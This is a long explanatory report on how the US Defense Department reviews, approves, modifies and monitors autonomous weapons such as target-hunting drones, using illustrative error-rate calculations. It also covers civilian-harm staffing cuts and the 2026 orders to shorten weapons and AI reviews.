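Passing the earlier reviews makes a weapon available to troops, but a commander must still decide whether to use it in a particular operation. This is the first decision made with knowledge of the actual terrain, enemy and civilians, which testers and lawyers could only anticipate. Once the weapon is in use, engineers will update it and the enemy will adapt to it, so officials may have to reopen completed reviews.

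### What must be in place before a mission

Under the U.S. Department of Defense directive, the service that owns a weapon must certify that it has trained the operators to use the weapon with appropriate judgment. The training must cover the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement (orders on when, where and against whom troops may use force). Training usually comes before the operation, so the service may have to teach the rules it reasonably expects will apply.

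Rules of engagement can forbid the use of a weapon that has passed every review. If they require an operator to see each target within five kilometres of a town, the tank-hunting drone is not allowed to search there by itself. Looser rules don't expand what the drone may do, because commanders must use it consistently with its testing, training and approval. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites more than a dozen current and former national security personnel who said the Trump administration had lowered the level of authorisation required for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. A longer list of permitted targets does not make the drone better at recognising them, and a more junior officer authorising its use may never have seen its test report.

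The commander also sets the area and duration of each search. The 2012 directive limited only duration. Scharre explains that the 2023 version also limits area, so the department cannot field an autonomous weapon that roams without limits. The directive sets no maximum for either.

| What the commander needs | Who provides it | Earlier findings it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Certified operators | The service | Operational tests with ordinary troops |
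| Tactics and training | The service | Test reports on how the weapon fails |
| Rules of engagement that allow the weapon | Higher command | The legal review and any restrictions it recommended |
| Limits of area and time | The commander | Tests of whether the weapon keeps to them, including under jamming |
| An estimate of civilian harm | The commander's staff | The measured rate of wrong attacks and the warhead's effects |

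A commander can't fill gaps in this evidence the night before a mission. For example, if nobody has tested the drone against false navigation signals, marking an area on the map may not protect people outside it.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The joint targeting doctrine sets out how US forces decide what to attack. The latest public edition dates from 2018, but Bloomberg News reviewed the unclassified revision of April 2026. According to Bloomberg, a new chapter on the future of targeting says that AI could start actions while humans monitor them, whereas a human now starts each action. The chapter adds that the speed of future warfare and enemies' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

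Suppose software proposes 60 attacks an hour and a careful operator can examine only 30. If a human must start each attack, the other 30 wait, but if a human only monitors, they go ahead unexamined. Waiting may be worse when the targets are incoming missiles, but it usually isn't when they are vehicles on a road.

The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix on earlier attempts at automation adds that automation does not replace human thinking. Whatever tools they use, commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks and for obeying the law of war. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI but does not provide them. The overdue update to Directive 3000.09 could do so.

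The Pentagon says its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The new chapter is consistent with that because it describes a possible future. The doctrine does not approve any weapon, and an autonomous weapon would still have to pass the reviews in the directive.

### Estimating harm to civilians

The Joint Staff listed a stronger focus on reducing civilian harm among the doctrine's main changes. For an ordinary strike, specialists study a particular target. *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026) describes how specialists watch people entering and leaving a building to learn whether it is a headquarters or a school, and consider whether a smaller bomb would be enough. According to Allam, the department's 2022 plan on civilian harm also called for mapping the presence of civilians in real time before an attack.

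This work is harder for a drone that searches for targets inside a marked area. Nobody knows in advance which object it will attack, so the specialists have to consider everything it might encounter. At the earlier error rate, the drone mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank. If it examines 20 civilian vehicles per search, it will make at least one such mistake on about one mission in 50. If it examines 200, as it might in a busier area, it will do so on about nine in 50. Testers can provide the error rate, but somebody has to count the traffic on the road itself, which may be ten times heavier on market day.

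The department has lost most of its civilian-harm staff. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) reports that the civilian-harm programme shrank from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, said it needed at least nine specialists, but it went from 16 to one by the start of the war with Iran. The department's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 staff to nine during 2025, according to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). It also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records, and officials told Turse that its remaining staff may not investigate major incidents.

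Hegseth has long complained that restrictive rules limit troops too much, and the Army's acting secretary called the programme redundant. Most commanders disagreed. In early 2025 Hegseth let them choose between cutting 65 per cent of the staff, keeping only a small central office, and closing the programme. Nine chose the 65 per cent cut, the mildest option, and two rejected all three. Central Command defended the specialists on military grounds, arguing that deeper cuts would make US operations less effective because troops would misidentify more targets.

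In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, who as under secretary for policy also votes in the senior reviews, proposed restoring the programme to 70 full-time posts. Fadel and Bowman reported that Hegseth had not approved the plan by 31 August. Despite the staff cuts, the Department of War's *Directive-type Memorandum 26-001* (2026), issued in June, still relies on the department's 2023 instruction on civilian harm. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that in September the United States was absent from a meeting on protecting civilians held by a multinational group it had co-founded.

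Some officials expect software to do part of the work. The centre has been developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments, and The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* quotes a defence official who called Maven a "better layer of protection" for civilians. Software could count vehicles in far more video than nine people could watch. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg News that automated checks against public maps might also flag anomalies for people to review. These flags would be of little use if a command had no staff free to investigate them.

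The department counted 153 civilian deaths from its operations in 2025, excluding deaths in its strikes on boats, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Current and former officials told Allam that the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced the harm, though the total alone cannot show by how much. The dispute intensified after the February strike on the girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. Early accounts of the unpublished investigation attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, according to ProPublica.

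### When a change requires new approval

Under Directive 3000.09, an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved version, so that the weapon falls outside the scope of the approval. Scharre considers this list one of the more consequential additions of 2023, because it specifies which kinds of change matter.

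Unlike a change of algorithm, a change of mission, environment, targets or countermeasures need not involve the weapon itself. A commander can change the mission, environment or targets with an order, and the enemy can change the countermeasures, for instance by building wooden frames around tanks so that they look like lorries. Tests from the previous year may then provide little evidence of how a drone will perform, even if nobody has altered it, and an office that examines only software releases will miss the change.

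The directive does not define "substantially", and the service that wants to keep using the weapon decides whether to submit it again. A resubmitted weapon must go through both senior reviews again. This process suits a major redesign better than a software update, which engineers may have finished before anyone realises it needs approval.

Smaller changes still require tests. After the initial operational tests, testers must check that changes have not degraded critical safety features. They must also identify any new operating states (conditions such as searching, tracking, waiting for an operator or diving). The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can order extra tests of each new or revised state. If engineers change how the system moves between states, the whole weapon may need further operational tests.

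A small change to the moves allowed between states can remove a safeguard. For example, an update that lets the drone go straight from tracking to diving adds no new state, but it takes away the operator's chance to object. Going from four states to five also raises the number of possible moves from 12 to 20.

Retraining the recognition software may leave the system's states and the transitions between them unchanged. Testers must still check whether retraining has damaged critical safety features, so the service should list the ability to tell a tank from a bus as one of those features.

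### Six small updates

Suppose that the three officials approve the drone to hunt one model of tank in open fields by day, and accept up to 10 wrong attacks in 10,000 missions. The approved version makes about five, the rate in the earlier example of a drone whose radar must confirm what its camera identifies. Engineers then release six updates, with these invented but plausible results:

| Version | What changes | Wrong attacks per 10,000 missions | Rise since last version | Rise since approval |
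|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | – | 5 | – | – |
| 1 | Recognises a newer variant of the tank | 6 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | Accepts a weaker match, because the enemy now uses nets | 8 | 33% | 60% |
| 3 | Searches until dusk | 10 | 25% | 100% |
| 4 | Searches fields beside roads | 13 | 30% | 160% |
| 5 | Searches at night with a heat sensor it already carried | 17 | 31% | 240% |
| 6 | Attacks artillery built on the same hull | 22 | 29% | 340% |

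If the service seeks a new review only when an update raises the rate by at least 50 per cent, it will never seek one. But version 4 already exceeds the rate that the officials accepted, and version 6, which attacks two kinds of vehicle at night beside roads, is more than four times as unreliable as the approved drone. The threshold applies to each update separately, so it does not limit the total increase. Nine successive rises of 30 per cent would increase the rate more than tenfold without triggering a review.

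The directive compares a modified weapon with the "previously approved" one, so the service should measure the change from the version the officials approved. But the directive does not require a running total of changes, and engineers have good reasons to compare each version with the last. If mistakes jump after Tuesday's release, the cause is probably something changed in that release. The engineers may also object that the approved version is out of date, since it would miss most tanks under nets. If they are right, the service could ask the officials to approve a newer version as the standard.

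Small differences are also very hard to measure. The service would need to fly each version about 200,000 times to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise from version 3 to version 4 with a conventional statistical test. Detecting the rise from the approved version to version 6 would take about 7,300 flights of each. Testers who compare only neighbouring versions can therefore truthfully report no significant difference every time. Running every version on the same large set of recorded images would cost much less, but it would test only recognition.

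Some of the necessary records should already exist. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that the department's new software rules require teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. These records can help reviewers reconstruct what engineers did, but not how far the drone's behaviour has changed since its approval. To show that change, the service could attach a page to each release comparing it with the approved version on the five features in the directive.

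A service that expects to make all six changes could also ask for a wider approval at the start. It would then have to test the drone at night and beside roads before fielding it, which takes longer at first but could avoid several later reviews.

### Monitoring after fielding

The directive requires the service that owns a weapon to monitor whether changes in its design or surroundings call for more tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets standards for collecting the data. Before fielding, the senior reviewers must verify that a system is in place to detect changes in the environment, the data reaching the weapon and how troops use it. Scharre connects these duties to AI's brittleness, its tendency to fail when conditions change. Exempt weapons and weapons with a waiver also need monitoring, but no senior reviewer has to check that it is in place.

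Counting wrong attacks is too slow a way to notice that the drone's behaviour has changed. A unit that flies version 6 on 200 missions a month has only a 36 per cent chance of making a wrong attack in that month, and it may never learn of the attack. Analysts need to track something that happens more often. In the approved version, the radar should reject a false "tank" from the camera about twice in 200 missions, roughly 19 times as often as the drone makes a wrong attack. If rejections rise to ten a month, something has changed, and engineers can investigate before the drone makes a wrong attack. This works only if the drone is designed to transmit its records before it dives.

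The directive sets no budget or schedule for monitoring, and no error rate at which troops must stop using the weapon. A programme office may move its staff to the next project after delivering the last drone. The manufacturer may hold the flight records under a contract that has ended, and the combat unit has other duties. In the audit KJZZ described, three officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their projects. They may have had such gaps in mind.

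If nobody monitors the system after fielding, the approvals remain formally valid while the evidence behind them goes out of date. Instructors keep teaching the old limits, and lawyers keep relying on the old error rate because nobody has given them a new one. The first warning may be a report from local people about a burned-out bus, and the department has cut most of the staff who would have investigated it. A service could reduce this danger by funding monitoring from the same budget line as the drones, so that it could not buy another batch without also paying people to read the records from the last one.

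## Why staged approval works and why one shortened stage looks harmless

No review of a weapon catches every fault. Testers miss faults that appear only in conditions they did not try, lawyers depend on the testers' figures, and senior officials have limited time to read. A series of reviews can still work well, because a fault reaches the troops only if every reviewer misses it. But when several offices each shorten their own review, each can overlook much of the damage because it expects the others to catch what it misses.

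Engineers have relied on this principle since 1956, when the mathematician John von Neumann described how to build a reliable computer from unreliable vacuum tubes. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) explains the calculation. If each of two parts has one chance in 10,000 of failing during some period, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in 100 million. Aviation regulators need this calculation because they allow a critical system no more than one failure in a billion hours, which is too long to test.

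### Five imperfect gates

Suppose that a new drone has a serious fault, such as a tendency to mistake one kind of bus for a tank. If gate *i* catches the fault with probability d_i, it misses the fault with probability 1 − d_i. If the gates err independently, the probability that the fault escapes all n of them is

(1 − d_1) × (1 − d_2) × … × (1 − d_n)

The table applies this to five gates, using catch rates invented for illustration. The last two columns show how much the escape rate rises, in percentage points, when a gate's catch rate is halved, depending on whether the other four gates are intact or have already had their catch rates halved.

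| Gate | Faults caught | Caught after halving | Added escapes if cut first | Added escapes if cut last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior review before development | 60% | 30% | 0.9 | 7.7 |
| Developmental testing | 70% | 35% | 1.4 | 9.6 |
| Weapon safety | 50% | 25% | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Operational testing | 60% | 30% | 0.9 | 7.7 |
| Senior review before fielding | 50% | 25% | 0.6 | 6.0 |

With all five gates at full strength, 400 of every 1,000 faults get past the first gate, 120 past the second, 60 past the third, 24 past the fourth and 12 past the fifth, so 1.2 per cent escape. Halving the share of faults that developmental testing catches raises this to 2.6 per cent. Halving the share caught at all five gates raises it to 17.9 per cent, about 15 times the original rate.

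Cutting developmental testing lowers its catch rate by 35 percentage points whether it is cut first or last, but the loss matters only for faults that the other four gates would miss. At full strength, those gates miss 4 per cent of faults, so the cut lets through another 1.4 per cent of all faults (0.35 × 4 per cent). If their catch rates have already been halved, they miss almost 28 per cent, and the same cut lets through another 9.6 per cent.

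An office that assumes the other reviews are at full strength can therefore be right that shortening its own will let few extra faults through. If all five offices do this in the same month, their estimates add up to 4.4 percentage points, and an official who adds that to the original rate will expect 5.6 per cent of faults to escape. The true figure is more than three times that, even though each office calculated its own estimate correctly.

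When all five gates are weak, restoring developmental testing alone cuts the escape rate from 17.9 to 8.3 per cent. That reverses more than half of the increase caused by weakening all five.

### Gates that miss the same faults

Real gates do not err independently, and a case from aviation shows how misleading it can be to assume that they do. On 24 June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean. The aircraft could fly fairly safely on one engine, and the industry considered the failure of all four so unlikely that it had taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. But the aircraft had flown through volcanic ash, which clogged every engine. The engines restarted after it descended out of the cloud, and the crew landed in Jakarta.

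Reviews of a weapon have a similar weakness if they all use the same test flights. Suppose 10 per cent of the drone's serious faults appear only over snow, and nobody has flown it there. The senior reviewers who look at the design might still think of snow, but the four later gates, which rely on the flight data, will catch none of these faults. Even if every gate catches the same overall share of faults as in the table, 4.5 per cent of serious faults now escape instead of 1.2 per cent, and most of those are snow faults.

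Flying the drone over snow would reveal problems that another reviewer reading the same data would miss. Downer describes how engineers try to make backup systems different, for instance by having one measure temperature and the other pressure. Experiments suggest that systems with varied backups are safer than those with identical ones, but less safe than they would be if the backups were fully independent. Designers who share an idea of normal conditions tend to be surprised by the same things. Engines built to withstand birds of up to four pounds will all be vulnerable to a 20-pound swan, however different they are inside.

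A second review team also adds more when its methods and data differ from the first team's. A team that tries to fool the drone with its own camouflage and photographs adds more than a second team of statisticians working from the first team's spreadsheet. But if both teams trained on the same desert range, they may both overlook how the drone performs in snow.

Shared data also makes some cuts less harmful. In the snow example, halving the senior review before fielding adds only 0.3 points to the escape rate, half as much as before, because the other gates catch much of what it would have caught. A service could reasonably shorten a review that repeats others and spend the time on flights in new conditions.

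### Gates that pass on their weakness

Cutting one gate can weaken the later gates that use its findings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found this at NASA when she studied the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Before each launch, engineers had to defend their risk assessments in a four-level Flight Readiness Review that was meant to be adversarial. But the upper levels depended on the project groups for engineering information. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that each time a project group judged a known problem safe to fly with, its evidence and conclusions went up the hierarchy and became the basis for the next assessment. The review ended up ratifying the project groups' decisions instead of challenging them.

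NASA's safety staff were also in a weak position, because they depended on the agency for money and authority and could not run their own tests that might contradict the engineers. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that safety staff who did not speak up could not provide the "checks and balances" that were their job.

Suppose that halving developmental testing also reduces what the safety board and the final senior review catch, from 50 to 40 per cent each, because both work from a thinner report. Operational testers fly the drone themselves, so their rate stays the same. The escape rate in the model then rises to 3.7 per cent, instead of the 2.6 per cent that the testing office would calculate. The extra 1.1 points come from the weaker safety board and senior reviews, though nobody decided to cut either one.

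Limited testing can also make the next review stricter. A lawyer may ask for more test flights, or missing software analysis may worsen a safety rating. This happens only if the test report plainly states how little testing was done and the next office has the time and authority to object.

Even faults that a later stage catches can add expense, because a fault usually costs more to fix the later someone finds it. According to Downer, Boeing had to redesign the 747-400's wiring late in certification because European regulators read a rule on separating wires more strictly than American regulators did.

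When early gates are weak, more faults reach the later ones. Suppose a drone has ten serious faults, which engineers repair one after another. Each takes one week to fix if found at the design stage, three weeks in developmental testing and ten weeks later on. With all gates at full strength, the drone needs on average about 25 weeks of repairs. If the service halves the strength of the first two gates, it needs about 51. Unless those two cuts save more than 26 weeks, the drone arrives later than it would have without them, and with more undetected faults.

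### Why the cost stays out of sight

A delay is easy to see because it can be counted in days and somebody has to explain it. But a fault that shortened testing missed may appear years later in another command, and investigators may never connect it with the skipped test flights.

Suppose that the department fields ten new weapons a year, each with one serious fault at the start. With all five gates intact, the chance that no fault escapes in two years is 79 per cent. With developmental testing halved, it is still 59 per cent. After two clean years, an official who initially thought the cut equally likely to be harmless or as damaging as in the model should be only 57 per cent confident that it was harmless, though in practice people conclude far more from a clean record.

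Vaughan's work on Challenger is the classic account of how they come to do so. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas had been damaging them in flight for years. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how engineers tried repairs, including a heat-resistant putty, and how NASA came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, which convinced the engineers that they understood the problem. Eventually the damage was so common that it looked like normal operation. Vaughan uses the term "normalisation of deviance" for this process, in which people inside an organisation gradually come to treat as ordinary what an outsider would find alarming.

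Before the Challenger disaster, 24 shuttle launches had succeeded. By the rule for test flights without failures, that record could rule out only a failure rate above about 12 per cent per launch.

In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), Vaughan recalls that she chose the case as an example of misconduct, but discovered in the 13th month of her research that the managers' supposed violations she had picked complied fully with NASA's rules. She concluded that the accident was a mistake rather than misconduct. Honest officials may likewise fail to notice when reviews have become too short, since NASA's staff believed they had done all they could for safety because they had followed every procedure.

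A shortened weapons review may be even harder to notice than a burnt O-ring. NASA's engineers could inspect the boosters after a flight and see the damage, but a test that nobody ran leaves nothing to inspect. After a year without an incident, the shorter test becomes the usual one, and the next proposal to save time is compared with it instead of the original.

The psychologist James Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compares a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up. Some holes come from what he calls active failures, such as an operator switching off an alarm. Others come from latent conditions, which result from decisions by designers and managers and may lie dormant for years. His examples include time pressure, understaffing and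 inexperience.

Those examples matter here because a single decision can put all the gates under time pressure at once. The multiplication above assumes the holes in each slice are independent, but a hiring freeze or a general order to hurry enlarges the holes in every slice together. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) traces how Reason developed the model over about ten years, with direct influence from John Wreathall, and how others have since criticised it. The model does not provide catch rates, so it is better for finding where defences might fail together than for calculating how often they will.

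Reason also borrows a description of reliability as a "dynamic non-event". People keep a system safe by constantly making small adjustments, and when they succeed, nothing happens to draw attention to their work. A safety engineer who persuades a designer to move a switch may prevent an accident, but an accident that didn't happen leaves no record. If managers judge the engineer's office by its record, it will seem to have done nothing.

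Reviews can also weaken without anyone deciding to shorten them. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. According to GAO, a radar aircraft was on patrol to warn and control the operation's aircraft, including the helicopters. Almost two years of investigation found no single culprit, and everyone had behaved much as one would expect. *Friendly Fire*, a study by the Army officer Snook, explains the accident partly by "practical drift", which it defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

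When reviews become less thorough than their written procedures require, an office that wants to shorten its own review can underestimate the effect, because it knows the other offices' work mainly from those procedures. Suppose that all five gates now catch a fifth less than they should. Then 4.3 per cent of faults already escape, although the written rules imply 1.2 per cent. Halving what developmental testing now catches would raise that share by 2.7 percentage points, nearly twice the increase calculated from the written rules. To find this out, the office would have to ask what the other offices did on the last few weapons.

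### The case for fewer checks

Adding approval stages does not always make a system safer. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear sites could make them less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints much of his reasoning. He describes three problems: one failure can disable every safeguard at once, people can do less because they expect others to do the work ("social shirking"), and people can take bigger risks because they feel protected (overcompensation). The last two can arise among human reviewers because, unlike spare engines, they know about each other.

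Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, argues that people take less care over a check if they know that others have done it before them and will do it again afterwards. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down. Norman suspects that the fault survived partly because there were so many reviewers. He adds that dedicated workers will get round a safeguard that stops them doing their jobs, so an unworkable review may achieve little because staff bypass it.

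If Sagan and Norman are right about weapons reviews, removing a gate could reduce the number of faults that escape. Suppose that the staff at each of the five gates catch a fifth fewer faults than they could because they rely on the other four, so that 4.3 per cent of faults escape. If the department abolishes the final senior review and the remaining staff recover their full concentration, the rate falls to 2.4 per cent. If they carry on as before, it rises to 7.1 per cent. The result therefore depends on how the remaining staff respond to the cut, and they can respond only if they know about it. The worst arrangement is to remove a review without telling them, because they will continue to rely on a check that no longer takes place.

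Sagan's account also fits Challenger, and he uses the case to argue against Vaughan's explanation. Each critical joint had a second O-ring as a backup. The night before the launch, managers at Thiokol, the booster contractor, at first supported a delay because of the cold. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the backup, but the cold had stiffened both rings. Sagan thinks false confidence in the second ring explains why nobody demanded more time that night, and that Vaughan does not explain this adequately. The two explanations seem largely compatible, because years of safe returns would have made people trust the backup more. For weapons, Sagan's account suggests a separate risk, that a commander may send a drone over a town precisely because it has passed so many reviews.

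The strength of these effects is uncertain. In a reply, Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed that Sagan's result depends heavily on one assumption. In Sagan's example, a single guard is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard subtracts 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. Bunn instead had each extra guard multiply the others' effectiveness by 0.85. The force then performs much better than Sagan's and never collapses. With a multiplier of 0.95, its effectiveness approaches 100 per cent. Bunn also suggested that guards might fight harder in a larger force, since a few badly outnumbered guards would probably run. A later simulation by Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Shirking therefore seems likely to be real, but it may not be strong enough to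 make a particular review worthless.

Reviews can also stop good weapons. Having several gates in a row gives more chances to catch a fault, but a sound weapon has to pass every one of them. *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (Acquisition Talk, 2022) calculates that a process with 100 steps, each of which works 99 per cent of the time, succeeds only 36.6 per cent of the time. If each of the 11 gates described at the start wrongly blocks 5 per cent of good weapons, or holds them until they are obsolete, only 57 per cent get through. An argument for the gates based on their combined chance of catching faults should also include their combined chance of stopping good weapons.

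Some gates also catch almost nothing. If a sixth gate caught 5 per cent of faults, removing it would raise the escape rate only from 1.14 to 1.2 per cent. Even if the other five gates' catch rates were halved, removing the sixth would raise the escape rate by less than one percentage point, so it is a sensible first cut in almost any circumstances. Such a gate is hard to recognise, because a review that never rejects anything may be useless, or engineers may be fixing their designs beforehand because they know the review is coming.

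Finally, delay can kill people, for example at a base waiting for defences against drones. A review office overlooks these deaths if it counts only the accidents it prevents. Programme offices make a similar mistake when they count the days saved but not the faults that review failed to catch.

### When a cut is worth making

Both kinds of harm can go into one comparison. A cut is justified if the harm from the delay it avoids is greater than the added probability of a serious failure multiplied by the harm such a failure would do:

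D > p × c × m × H

Here D is the harm that the delay would cause, p is the probability that the weapon has a serious fault to begin with, c is the reduction in the gate's catch rate, m is the share of faults that all the other gates miss, and H is the harm if a fault escapes. The office that wants the cut controls only c and part of D. The other gates determine m.

In another example with invented numbers, a drone has a 50 per cent chance of having one serious fault, which would kill 100 people if it reached service undetected. Halving developmental testing would bring the drone into service three months sooner, and each month without it leads to one death.

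| State of the other four gates | Added chance of failure | Expected deaths added | Expected lives saved | Is the cut justified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at full strength | 0.7% | 0.7 | 3 | Yes |
| First senior review and operational testing halved | 2.1% | 2.1 | 3 | Yes |
| Those two and weapon safety halved | 3.2% | 3.2 | 3 | No, narrowly |
| All four halved | 4.8% | 4.8 | 3 | No |

Whether this cut is justified can change even when the drone, the test and the urgency stay the same. If the safety board loses half its staff between January and June, an official who approved the cut for one weapon in January cannot assume it is still justified in June.

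The rule can also support several cuts together. If halving each of the five gates fielded the drone three months sooner, halving them all would save 15 lives and lose about 8. That is worth doing, but halving every gate except developmental testing would be better, saving 12 lives and losing between 3 and 4. The time savings often don't add up, though, because several gates run in parallel. Shortening a safety review by three months gains nothing if the testers still need those months. If the five cuts together fielded the drone only six months sooner, they would save 6 lives and still lose 8. Before shortening a gate, officials should check that doing so would field the weapon sooner.

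Nobody will know these quantities exactly, and the comparison hides a moral question, since delay may kill the soldiers who need the drone, while an error may kill the passengers on the bus. Officials can still work backwards to see how much their decision depends on a guess. If the other gates are intact, the cut in the example saves lives overall unless an escaped fault would kill more than about 430 people. If the other gates are halved, the limit falls to about 60. An official who cannot say whether the fault would kill 20 people or 200 can approve the cut with some confidence in the first case, but not in the second.

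The harm also depends on how many weapons the service fields and where, so a shortened review that is justified for 20 drones over an empty desert may not be justified for 10,000 near towns. The service should repeat the comparison before it buys more.

Catch rates are easier to measure than they may seem. Bunn wanted to settle the dispute about guards with data from exercises, designed by people independent of the guards, in which mock attackers try to break into real sites. The Pentagon could similarly have an outside team plant known faults in test versions of a weapon's software, training images or design documents, and count how many each gate finds. Twenty planted faults would give only a rough catch rate, but they would also show whether the gates miss the *same* ones. The team would need to list every fault it planted so that engineers could remove them all afterwards.

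## Orders that shorten several reviews at once

In 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth twice told many review offices at once to speed up. His memoranda of 9 January apply to AI projects across the department, and his order of 28 September applies to equipment that detects or stops drones. The January memoranda are broader and vaguer than the September order, so their effect on weapons reviews is harder to predict. Much of what the September order cuts is probably waiting time.

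### The AI memoranda of January 2026

In the main memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth claimed, as he also did in his January speech, that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". By this he presumably meant AI that does not always do what its users intend. He did not estimate either risk. He also listed authorities to operate, testing and certification among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, along with obstacles to data sharing, contracting and hiring.

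The strategy requires the department to be able to deploy the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. At the earlier pace of 20 test flights a day, testers could make 600 flights in that time. If none led to a wrong attack, that would be evidence that the error rate is below about 1 in 200. But the deadline is aimed mainly at general-purpose models, such as chatbots, most of which only advise people. Testers can put many thousands of questions to a chatbot overnight, but they need longer to learn whether tired officers notice its mistakes.

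A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly may "waive non-statutory requirements" that slow AI down. It cannot waive requirements set by law, such as the ban on full-scale production of most major weapons before the operational test director has reported. Congress has also considered adding more statutory requirements. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* notes that both armed services committees' versions of the fiscal 2026 defence act required the department to develop governance frameworks for AI.

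However, most of the weapons reviews rest on department policy. Hegseth did not mention Directive 3000.09 in the strategy, so it stays in force, but nothing in the strategy stops the board from waiving its requirements. The same is true of the legal review. The directive lets only the deputy secretary waive senior review, and that specific rule should normally prevail over the board's general power to waive requirements. The directive has no similar rule for the tests it requires, so a programme manager could ask the board to drop a test that even the deputy secretary's waiver would leave in place.

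The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering sets up the board, votes in the senior review before development, and oversees standards for engineering tests. Emil Michael, who holds the post, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The strategy does not require the board to publish or explain its waivers.

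Hegseth also ordered monthly reports on how fast the department's seven leading AI projects deploy their systems. One of these projects develops AI agents for work from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. These effects could include mistakes, but the strategy does not require anyone to count them.

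The other two memoranda matter less for the reviews. According to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, one reorganises a data platform and the other makes Michael's office the sole leader on technology, with a new group to clear "bureaucratic blockers". Starting with the 2028 budget, officials in charge of weapons portfolios must also set aside money for rapid upgrades. More upgrades will mean more decisions about whether a changed weapon needs a new review.

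### The counter-drone order, gate by gate

The September order names four kinds of approval that have delayed counter-drone equipment and adds rules for all approvals of such equipment. The table classifies the order's main measures.

| Measure | Form of compression | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| One process for authority to operate | Less time; reuse | Mostly waiting, if somebody still checks each new network connection |
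| Faster approval of radio frequencies | Less time | Waiting, if the records of who uses each frequency are accurate |
| No repeat safety review without a material change | Reuse | Nothing at a similar site; possibly evidence about a different one |
| Legal review generally within ten days | Less time | Waiting for a familiar weapon; perhaps analysis for a new one |
| No extensive legal review of equipment that is not a weapon | Bypass | Very little |
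| Use of other offices' approvals and test results | Reuse | Depends on how similar the new use is |
| Interim approvals | Overlap | Some evidence arrives only after troops start using the system |
| Notice to Hegseth's office after 30 days without an answer | Less time | Waiting |

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer had 30 days to set up one department-wide process for granting authority to operate, which should cut approval times from months to days or weeks. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that the general counsel, Cyber Command and the services must help. The process covers only tested and validated systems, so most of the time saved should come from shorter queues and fewer repeated scans. The process would skip too much if a radar that was secure on the Army's network could join a different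 network without anyone examining the new connection.

Radars and jammers need a separate approval to use radio frequencies because their transmissions can cause interference, for example to aircraft near an airport. Hegseth set no target time for this approval but asked for recommendations within 30 days, probably because some of the deciding authorities are outside his department. He also backed Project Spectrum Strike, AI software that would coordinate and authorise the government's use of frequencies. This approval is safer to automate than most because much of the work is checking a request against a list of other users.

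The rule against repeat safety reviews applies when the system, configuration and use stay the same. Suppose an interceptor misses its target once in 20 shots and falls to the ground. At a desert base, the chance that it then kills someone might be 1 in 100,000, so the risk of a death is 1 in 2 million per shot. Under the military's safety standard, that is an "improbable" catastrophe and a medium risk. Beside a town, the chance that the falling interceptor kills someone might be 1 in 1,000, so the risk per shot is a hundred times higher, at 1 in 20,000. The standard classes that as a serious risk, and a more senior official must decide whether to accept it. The rule is safe if services treat the town as a different use, and the first approval should state that they do.

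Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon-led body that coordinates counter-drone work, will keep a shared collection of hazard assessments and approved precautions. This should help small bases that have no safety engineers. But a hazard left out of the shared assessment may be overlooked at every site, unless each service adds what it knows about its own sites.

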